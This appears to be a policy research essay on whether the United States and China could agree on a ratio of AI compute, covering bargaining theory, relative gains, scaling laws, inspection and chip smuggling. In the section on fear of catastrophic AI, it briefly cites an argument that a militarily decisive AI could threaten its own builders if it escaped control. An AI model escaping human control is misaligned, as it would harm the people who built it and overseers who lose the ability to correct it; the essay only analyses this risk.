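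This uncertainty can prevent a deal even when there are terms both sides would accept. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should make the same forecast, so a lasting disagreement suggests that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so they can't resolve the disagreement simply by telling each other what they know. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not persuade the Russians by saying so, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

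To justify a larger quota, Beijing could show American negotiators how many working processors its factories make and how much foreign-made memory its companies still hold. But if the figures revealed supplies obtained despite the export controls, Washington would try to cut them off.

Even shared data might not settle the matter. Fearon accepts that leaders with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, and he suspects that this may matter more than secret information. Leaders could easily disagree in this way about chip production five years ahead. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. By the same logic, one could know both sides' expectations and savings and still not know whether their negotiators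 would find a deal.

### Followers that refused a freeze

The Soviet Union twice refused proposals that would have stopped its nuclear buildup while it was behind. Both times it expected to catch up, and it later did.

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control at the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up trying to build one. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before international control began. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan that December, the Soviet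 Union abstained, and the plan went no further.

Washington was offering to end its monopoly on the atomic bomb, which it expected to last if there was no deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. Moscow was being asked to respect the monopoly, but expected to break it within a few years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviets tested their first in August 1949.

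The Baruch Plan would eventually have left both the United States and the Soviet Union without bombs, whereas a frozen compute ratio would keep one side ahead. Moscow also objected to the inspections and to losing its veto, so it might have refused the plan even if it had expected to stay behind.

President Johnson's proposal of January 1964 is a closer parallel. He suggested that the two countries explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and of their defences against them. The United States then had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have limited the Soviets to about a fifth of the combined total. They already had a large missile programme under way and had little to gain from stopping there. They rejected the freeze, built quickly, and had more than half of the total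 by 1970. Again, the inequality may not have been their only reason, since Soviet negotiators complained in public that the freeze meant inspection without disarmament.

Moscow became more willing to talk as it caught up militarily. When Johnson proposed discussions to "curb the strategic arms race" in January 1967, Premier Kosygin replied the next month that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Johnson announced in July 1968 that talks would begin soon. In an ABC report that day, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, Downs (1968) attributed Moscow's greater willingness to the Soviet Union's stronger military position. Both sides accepted rough parity in the resulting SALT talks.

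The Soviet Union could build missiles without American parts, but Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign equipment and memory that the United States and its allies can withhold. China therefore has less reason to expect to catch up than the Soviet Union did in 1964. However, Groves's mistake is a reason to be careful with American forecasts that a rival will stay behind.

### Leaders that chose to wait

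A leading power can refuse a deal for the opposite reason. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that American strength gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished".

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) uses this memo to explain why the early Cold War produced so little arms control. Some historians conclude that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement that Moscow might sign. Fearon thinks they saw the race as costly but held out for a better deal because they expected the Soviets to give way first.

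Fearon argues that states must agree on a treaty's terms before they can enforce them, and that the longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, governments made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. If a compute treaty were meant to last for decades, both sides would have a strong reason to argue over each point of the ratio, and the talks would have no obvious deadline. A short agreement with fixed quotas might be easier to sign, but both sides would be planning for the day it ended.

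Forecasts of Huawei's output give American officials the same reason to wait that Dulles had. If the American lead is going to grow from 10:1 to 20:1, a concession today would give up an advantage that Washington expects to keep. Beijing may also be waiting, until its factories can supply more memory. Both governments can prefer delay if each expects the ratio to move in its favor, but at least one of those expectations must be wrong.

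### Promises that a stronger country could break

Two governments might agree about the future and still fail to reach a deal. Suppose both expect China to be much stronger in ten years. China could promise today to keep to a small quota even then, but once it was strong enough to demand more, it would have a strong incentive to do so. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

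Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power must be. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each can secure for itself by fighting, B the total value to be divided from now on, and δ a number below one by which both sides discount the next period. Bargaining fails if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

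The left side is how much stronger state 1 becomes in one period, and the right side is the surplus that peace saves. If the shift is larger than the surplus, state 1 cannot credibly promise enough to keep state 2 from acting while it still has the advantage. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both sides are patient, the deal fails once state 1's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

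Tighter export controls are the closest equivalent to a preventive attack in a dispute over chips. If Washington expects China to demand a better ratio as soon as its factories improve, it may prefer to slow those factories now, while it can. Beijing also has reason to doubt that an agreed ratio would last. If a larger quota let the United States build a far more capable AI first, nothing in the treaty could stop it from using that AI to dictate new terms.

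Compute also resembles the strategic territory Fearon discusses, because giving some away changes the next round of bargaining. Powell reports Fearon's later finding that states can keep adjusting peacefully if each transfer changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single transfer causes a jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. This suggests that negotiators should raise China's quota in small annual steps. Small steps would help less if AI advanced in jumps, because a little more compute could then carry one country past a threshold its rival had not reached.

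A longer time horizon makes this problem worse. Tingley studied bargaining between states whose relative strength is shifting and found that the more a state values the future, the more reason it has to fight before its position declines.

### Fear of catastrophic AI

A shared fear of AI would increase the savings from a deal. Suppose a deal would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and each government fears the catastrophe as much as losing all the compute both countries have. The lower risk is then worth 0.05 to each of them. In the worked example, this raises each side's savings from 0.10 to 0.15, which is enough for a deal. If Washington feared the catastrophe ten times as much, the lower risk would be worth 0.50 to it, and it could even accept parity. These numbers are also invented, but a 5-point reduction is not extreme compared with the 10% chance of extinction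 that many experts give.

Fear on one side alone could also make a deal possible, but the frightened side would have to accept a less favorable ratio. If Washington's savings alone rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the acceptable ratios would run from 4:1 to 3:1. If Beijing's alone rose by the same amount, they would run from 9:1 to 5.7:1. A government that fears AI therefore has a reason to hide its fear.

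In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that both governments should fear a race to build superintelligence. They respond to the claim that the United States must race because superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. They add that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten the country that built it if it escaped control, and that whoever commanded it could overthrow democracy at home. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to do so.

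The argument depends on how a government rates its chances of controlling what it builds. An official who thinks an American superintelligence would probably obey Americans will be keener to win the race and will value each extra point of compute more. Fear of the rival's AI then makes a deal less attractive. Governments that fear AI whoever builds it have more reason to make a deal, but they might agree to ban the most dangerous projects, as Katzke and Futerman recommend, and leave the overall compute ratio alone.

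Neither government has shown much of this second kind of fear. Trump has dismissed it outright, though he later spoke favourably of guardrails, and Xi has called for human control while the party plans to increase computing power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans.

Such statements are weak evidence of what either government privately believes. In one of Fearon's models, an announcement that has no downside for the state making it changes neither the other side's demands nor the risk of war, because the state would make it whether or not it was true. A government's offer to limit its own compute would be more convincing, but neither Washington nor Beijing has made one.

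## When a rival's larger share outweighs one's own gain

A compute agreement could leave China richer and safer than no agreement would, but Beijing might still refuse it because the United States would gain more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival.

### Grieco's formula

The modern dispute began in the 1980s. Liberal institutionalists argued that states can cooperate for mutual benefit if international institutions help them trust each other. Realists stress that states have no higher authority to protect them, and they thought this view missed half the problem. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a partner who gains more today may be a more dangerous rival later, so a state may turn down a deal that would make it better off. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

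U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought that k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a cap on compute would bring China 3 units of benefit and the United States 9, and let k be the weight a country puts on the gap between the two gains. The cap is worth 3 − 6k to China, so China accepts only if its k is below 0.5. It is worth 9 + 6k to the United States, which values the deal more as its own k rises.

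Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that this formula is milder than Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more. By that rule, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 would refuse the deal. But with a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so the state would accept.

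Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state that a common enemy would otherwise destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. In the compute example, suppose that without a cap China would gain 4 units and the United States 20. No deal is then worth 4 − 16k to China, and the cap is better whenever k is above 0.1. A strong concern for relative gains now gives China a reason to sign. Beijing would be in this position if it believed the American forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia.

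The result also depends on how a government measures the gap. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argues that states care about percentage gains. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and a deal adds 9 and 3, the gap grows from 90 units to 96. But China's stock grows by 30% and the United States' by only 9%, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to about 8.4:1. A frozen ratio would be neutral by Mosher's measure, since both stocks would grow by the same percentage.

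### Why two powers are the hard case

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less among several. A small change to Grieco's formula shows why. Suppose China compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and only the United States joins the deal. With two rivals, the average is 4.5 and China accepts if k is below 2. With four, the average is 2.25, less than China's own gain of 3, so China accepts at any value of k. It falls behind the United States but moves ahead of the other three rivals.

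If China and the United States each care only about the other, neither can offset a relative loss to its rival by gaining on third countries. Those countries hold some AI compute, but American companies own part of it, and gaining on Europe would hardly make China's leaders feel safer. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not rely on those assumptions. Mosher later argued that the number of states usually rises because an existing state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did, and that relative gains can then continue to inhibit cooperation. But this dispute is about larger groups, so it is of little help to two governments dividing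 most of the world's compute between them.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, concern for relative gains should be less of an obstacle to a ban on superintelligence than to a general limit on chips, which both countries also want for ordinary business.

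### When an advantage becomes a threat

Grieco and his critics disagreed about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the difference lies in states' circumstances. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a teacher of international relations, explains this by comparing states to firms. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors behave differently, but economists assume that both want to maximise profit.

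In Powell's model, a state worries about a rival's larger gain if the rival could later use it to win a war with acceptable losses. If war would be too damaging for that, the state can take its own gain and ignore the gap. A government's sensitivity to such gaps, k, therefore needs explaining, and it can change with military technology. Grieco called the model constructive but said it left out other sources of sensitivity.

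A rival's larger share can hurt a state through coercion, even without war. In Fearon's (2018) model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms help a state defend itself or take territory, but they also influence how it settles other disputes with its rival. China could have reason to fear an American lead in AI even if it never expected an attack, because the lead might weaken its position over Taiwan or trade.

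The worst case is an advantage large enough for one side to eliminate the other, because promises of future cooperation are then worthless. Liberal theorists often use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show the benefits of cooperation. In the essay's version, each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat, so over three rounds each loses 3 points if both cooperate and 15 if both cheat. This comparison no longer holds if one player can eliminate the other after the first round.

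Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could do this only if military power leapt forward too fast for rivals to respond and the leader could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily. Beijing's k should therefore be low if it expects gradual progress and very high if it expects a leap.

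### From a compute ratio to a capability gap

Ten times the compute does not make a model ten times as capable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of the compute used to train it, so a tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11%. A small fall in error can still bring a large gain in useful skills, so the 11% figure doesn't measure how much weaker the country with less compute would be.

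It is easier to express the gap as a delay. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If both countries have the same algorithms, the one with less compute reaches its rival's present level after

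lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

where R is the compute ratio and g is the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. If chip stocks also grow 2.5-fold a year, g is about 7. If an agreement stops the growth of chips but not of algorithms, g falls to 2.8.

| US-China compute ratio | Lag if both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year | Lag if both stocks stop growing |
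|---|---|---|
| 10:1 (frozen) | 14 months | 27 months |
| 4:1 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1.75:1 (Plan A) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1:1 (parity) | None | None |

A cap on chips would nearly double the follower's delay at any given compute ratio, because the follower could no longer catch up by adding chips. If the agreement also stopped progress in algorithms, the follower would never reach the leader's level. Secrecy would lengthen the delay too. With both sides' chip stocks frozen, an algorithm that reached China six months late would add six months to the delay.

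The actual lag has been shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the leading American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 in a public contest where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Votes on everyday questions probably don't reflect differences on harder tasks, so Epoch AI's figure is the better guide.

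Several things could explain the short lag. Rival American companies split the country's compute among themselves and use much of it to serve customers, so the ratio between the largest training runs may be far below 10:1. Chinese developers can also read published research and, according to American agencies, have copied abilities from American models. An agreement that locked down algorithms, as Plan A would, might therefore widen the lag even while giving China a larger share of the chips.

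A lag between the best models also doesn't show how many copies each country can run. With equally good models, a country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many AI workers, though their output may be worth less than ten times as much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the value of AI agents depends on how much of their work people can check, and that people's time to check it grows far more slowly than compute. China has more people, so this bottleneck could favour it. But Catalini and colleagues also expect competition to push companies into using AI whose work nobody has checked, and a government in a crisis might do the same.

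Research could have the opposite effect. If AI systems do most of the research on algorithms, the country that can run more of them may improve its algorithms faster, and a fixed compute ratio would then produce a growing gap in capability. This case should worry Beijing most, and the seven-month average is weak evidence about it because people still did most of the research over those years.

### Enough missiles, but no agreed amount of compute

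Beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons do little more damage. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith published calculations from the Pentagon, where they had been analysts. If 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets in the Soviet Union, they would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise the figures to 39% and 77%.

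A state that is sure it can retaliate on this scale has what strategists call sufficiency, and it can tolerate a rival with many more weapons. The number that would survive an attack matters more than the number in the arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in 1990, when they agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems" so that neither would gain by striking first. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists have a similar idea, "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. China has fewer warheads than the United States but does not need as many to deter an attack.

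No government has said how much compute would be enough. A country may need AI to find flaws in its own software before a rival's AI does, in which case how much it needs depends on how much the rival has. The same is true of economic competition. If no amount is known to be enough, any compute a rival adds is a possible threat, which keeps k high.

China's nuclear weapons might limit that threat. As long as they could survive an American attack, even a large lead in AI would not let Washington dictate terms on matters for which China would risk nuclear war. Beijing might then be more willing to accept a smaller compute quota if the agreement also protected its deterrent, for example by banning the use of AI to track missile submarines. But such a ban would be hard to verify, and the deterrent would not protect Chinese companies from cyberattacks or lost markets.

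### Whether a low cap makes a ratio safer

Lower quotas do not by themselves narrow the gap between two countries' models. Under the scaling law, 10 units of compute against 1 gives the same proportional difference in error as 1,000 against 100. A low cap could still make the gap less dangerous by keeping both sides below the level at which AI becomes a decisive weapon.

Suppose a decisive military capability takes 50 units of compute. With quotas of 40 units for the United States and 4 for its rival, neither country could develop it, while with quotas of 1,000 and 100, both could. Quotas in between, such as 100 and 10, are the dangerous ones because only the United States could develop the capability. A cap at today's stocks is safer than a higher one only if today's stocks are below the threshold.

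A 10:1 lead in compute, whatever it is worth with present AI, did not let the United States impose its terms in the dispute over rare earths.

But better algorithms would lower the threshold. If the compute required halves every eight months, the threshold falls from 50 units to 40 in under three months, and the United States can build the weapon. China, with 4 units, cannot do so until about month 29. That would leave it at a decisive disadvantage for about 27 months, the same delay that a 10:1 ratio produces in the table. A low cap postpones this period but does not shorten it. A smaller ratio would shorten it, as would the limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose, which would apply equally to both countries.

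Washington would worry about the opposite danger. Under parity, the two countries would cross the threshold at about the same time, and the United States would lose the months in which it alone had the capability. An American official who expected to use that time to prevent a Chinese attack would see parity as a loss of security even if the cap were very low.

### Experiments on relative gains

Governments also have to defend a deal to citizens, who may weigh the rival's gain differently. In *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) tested how people weigh another country's gains, using a survey experiment on a sample of Americans. Participants judged a trade policy. Mutz and Kim randomly varied whether Americans, people in the partner country or both would gain or lose from it, so differences in support could be traced to those gains and losses.

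Americans gave more weight to their compatriots' gains than to foreigners'. Those who saw trade as a competition between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. In Grieco's terms, their k, or sensitivity to relative gains, was above zero even though the policy had nothing to do with weapons. An American president would probably face more of this concern about relative gains over compute, since politicians in both parties describe AI as a race with China.

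Economists have studied a similar attitude with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Responders often reject offers below a fifth of the total, giving up money to deny the proposer a larger sum. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained such results with a formula that matches Grieco's for the player who gets less. To fit the evidence, they assumed that 30% of people have a k of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4.

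If people with the preferences Fehr and Schmidt assumed voted on the cap that brings China 3 units and the United States 9, 30% would accept it, 30% would be indifferent and 40% would refuse. Responders in laboratory ultimatum games can't be rejecting offers out of fear of attack, because the proposer can't use the money against them. They probably reject them as unfair, a motive Powell's model leaves out. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that many people dislike getting more than others, whereas Grieco assumed that states always welcome a lead. A Chinese public with attitudes like those in Fehr and Schmidt's model might therefore resist a 10:1 ratio even if its government were sure that the American lead posed no military threat.

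## Inspection, secrecy and errors in counting chips

A government that accepted a compute ratio would want to know whether its rival was keeping to it. Inspectors could find out, but they might also learn other secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their arms.

### Why some deals fail at every level of inspection

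In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm and state A watches it. (The results are similar in an appendix where both states can arm and inspect.) In each period, A proposes how to settle their disputes, and B decides whether to invest secretly in weapons. The attempt costs c and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B becomes stronger and can demand better terms. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which B can raise by letting inspectors in.

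Let S be the surplus that a deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let G be how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after being punished. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, B keeps to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − c

The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time and reduces B's payoff by 2, the surplus is 40, and successful cheating brings B 100. A then has to catch at least 31% of failed attempts. If successful cheating would bring B 200, A has to catch at least 94%.

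The deal also has to be safe for B. Inspectors may learn where B's forces are weak, and A might then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. B can therefore allow only limited inspection. Suppose B's limit is a detection rate of 60%. If B would gain 100 by cheating, A needs a rate of at least 31%, so any rate from 31% to 60% supports a deal. If B would gain 200, A needs 94%, so no level of inspection works. In the full model, a bigger gain from cheating also lowers B's limit, because B could shut the inspectors out and arm openly.

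Without the trade-off, the two states could make a deal no matter how tempting cheating was, because B could let inspectors go anywhere without losing anything. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a state allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less watching than one allowed none, because a few extra weapons would change the balance less. By the same reasoning, a compute quota should need less inspection than a total ban on advanced AI chips.

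### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races. In the Iraqi case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he still had a programme to hide.

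Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Espionage was enough to count them, so the naval limits of 1922 did not need inspectors. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspections could have shown that they hadn't. Britain refused inspections because its military stocks had run so low that it relied on other countries not knowing their size. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard".

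The Cold War test compares talks that failed with similar talks that succeeded. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 missile freeze had failed, partly because satellites had since become good enough to count missile silos. Satellites could not track the smaller mobile missiles under discussion in the 1980s, so the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

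The three tests cover wars and arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they don't rule out other explanations. One is that Moscow had nearly caught up with Washington by the time of SALT.

### Chips with civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a different explanation for SALT. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the end of the decade the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so an observer could tell them apart even without better satellites.

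Vaynman and Volpe generalise from 24 military technologies, asking how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Warships have guns and armour that merchant ships lack, so spies can count them. Nuclear fuel plants look the same whatever their purpose, but they are isolated from most other secrets, so states can let inspectors in. Technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that are used everywhere fall into what they call the "dead zone", where inspection intrusive enough to work would expose too much. They include cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this zone. The only arms treaty they found for any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

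Coe and Vaynman expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because only the inner workings of a system would reveal its purpose. A compute quota avoids part of this problem because it limits all AI chips, so inspectors don't need to know what each one is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian or military, and spies might have been able to check compliance, but the ban would also have deprived them of cars and lorries. A compute quota would likewise be easier to check than a limit on military AI, but it would restrict ordinary business.

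Even with a quota, inspections could expose sensitive information. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army, and an inspector counting its chips could learn something about all of them.

### Why the weaker side may want secrecy

Chinese officials and scholars have argued for decades that transparency about nuclear weapons favours the strong. If an enemy knew how many missiles a small arsenal contained and where they were, it might be able to destroy them all in one attack. Uncertainty about the numbers therefore helps protect the weaker country. Chinese officials add that a state should first be open about its intentions, and they cite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

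This argument applies only partly to compute. A missile deters an attack if it survives the first strike, whereas a data centre is useful mainly in peacetime, and the largest ones are hard to hide anyway. But a full inventory would give American planners a list of targets for sabotage and could expose the suppliers of smuggled chips. And if China had fewer working chips than foreigners believed, Beijing would have a shortage to hide, as the British Admiralty did.

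Beijing has already objected to tracking in American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

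The Chip Security Act, the bill behind the dispute, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had ended up in forbidden places, such as an on-site audit or a signal from the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that it does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that would stop a chip working outside a set area. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, compares it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a back door for the government. In 1994, a researcher found that outsiders could get in through the back door.

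American industry also disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act. Congress had still not settled the matter in early December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

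The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would leave chips in American data centres untracked, so Washington would learn about China's stock without Beijing learning about America's. A treaty could require the same tracking on both sides, but the two governments would need an operator they both trusted. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, recommends that an independent company certified by the US Commerce Department run the system. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty.

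### What the United States would have to hide

The stronger side also has secrets that inspections could expose. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Between the world wars, American officials had opposed inspections partly because Japan might learn how weak the Philippines' defences were.

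The most valuable secret in AI is probably a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied the weights of the best American model could run it without paying for the research or the training. American data centres also run software for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If American models are better than Chinese ones, the United States has more to lose from a theft during an inspection.

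Coe and Vaynman give a reason to expect the opposite. They argue that inspection is less risky for an open society, where the press reports on the economy and civilian firms own the sites, because rivals already know much of what inspectors would see. By that reasoning, inspection would reveal more new information about China than about the United States. American companies announce their data centres to investors, while the Chinese government controls the press and can treat the location of a computing centre as a state secret.

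How much either side reveals depends on what the inspectors check. To enforce a quota, they need to count chips and confirm that they stay where they are. To enforce a limit on training runs, they also need to know what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak it, but calls such a data centre "a tall order". So although a limit on training runs would be easier than a quota for China to defend at home, both countries would find it harder to open to inspection.

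Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if both sides trust the inspector to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's infiltration of the weapons inspection teams in Iraq gives Beijing a reason to doubt that it would.

### How smuggled chips change the ratio

The number of chips in China is uncertain, largely because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

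Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. The first method added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, which is mostly a guess based on crimes such as tax evasion. This gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, and gave about 700,000. The two results are close but not fully independent, because some press reports contributed to both. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had a median of 452,000 and a similarly wide range.

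To see how much this matters for a ratio, one needs a figure for each country. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI data that put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips at the end of 2025 and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. If 72% of the world's stock is in the United States, as Epoch AI's count by location suggests, the American total is about 14.5 million. The ratio without smuggled chips is then about 13:1. The table shows how it changes if inspectors have missed a given number of chips in one country or the other:

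| Uncounted H100-equivalents | Ratio if they are in China | Ratio if they are in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9:1 | 12.9:1 |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 10.3:1 | 13.2:1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 8.1:1 | 13.5:1 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 5.3:1 | 14.4:1 |

The median amount equals 59% of China's counted stock but less than 5% of the American stock. If it is in China, it cuts the American lead from about 13:1 to 8:1, whereas if it is in the United States, the ratio hardly changes. Beijing still could not ignore a hidden American stock of that size, because it would match the entire stock that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

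These ratios are only illustrative because they combine figures that aren't quite comparable. The world and Chinese totals are for the end of 2025, while the 72% comes from an estimate published in October 2026. The American figure counts chips by location and the Chinese one by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to "chips", though the numbers fit Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. The smuggling estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, as American rules generally allowed at the time.

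Chips that are hard to classify can also cause counting errors. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Negotiators could class these as Chinese chips, because Huawei designed them, or as contraband. Misclassifying them could lead negotiators to count them twice or not at all.

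Suppose negotiators froze the ratio at 13:1 and inspectors then found another 660,000 H100-equivalents that had been smuggled into China. China would be 59% over its quota despite having acquired no chips since signing. Beijing could prevent this by declaring the smuggled chips beforehand, which under a frozen ratio would also give it a larger quota. But Washington would then have to reward China for breaking American export controls, or at least promise not to use the declaration against the suppliers.

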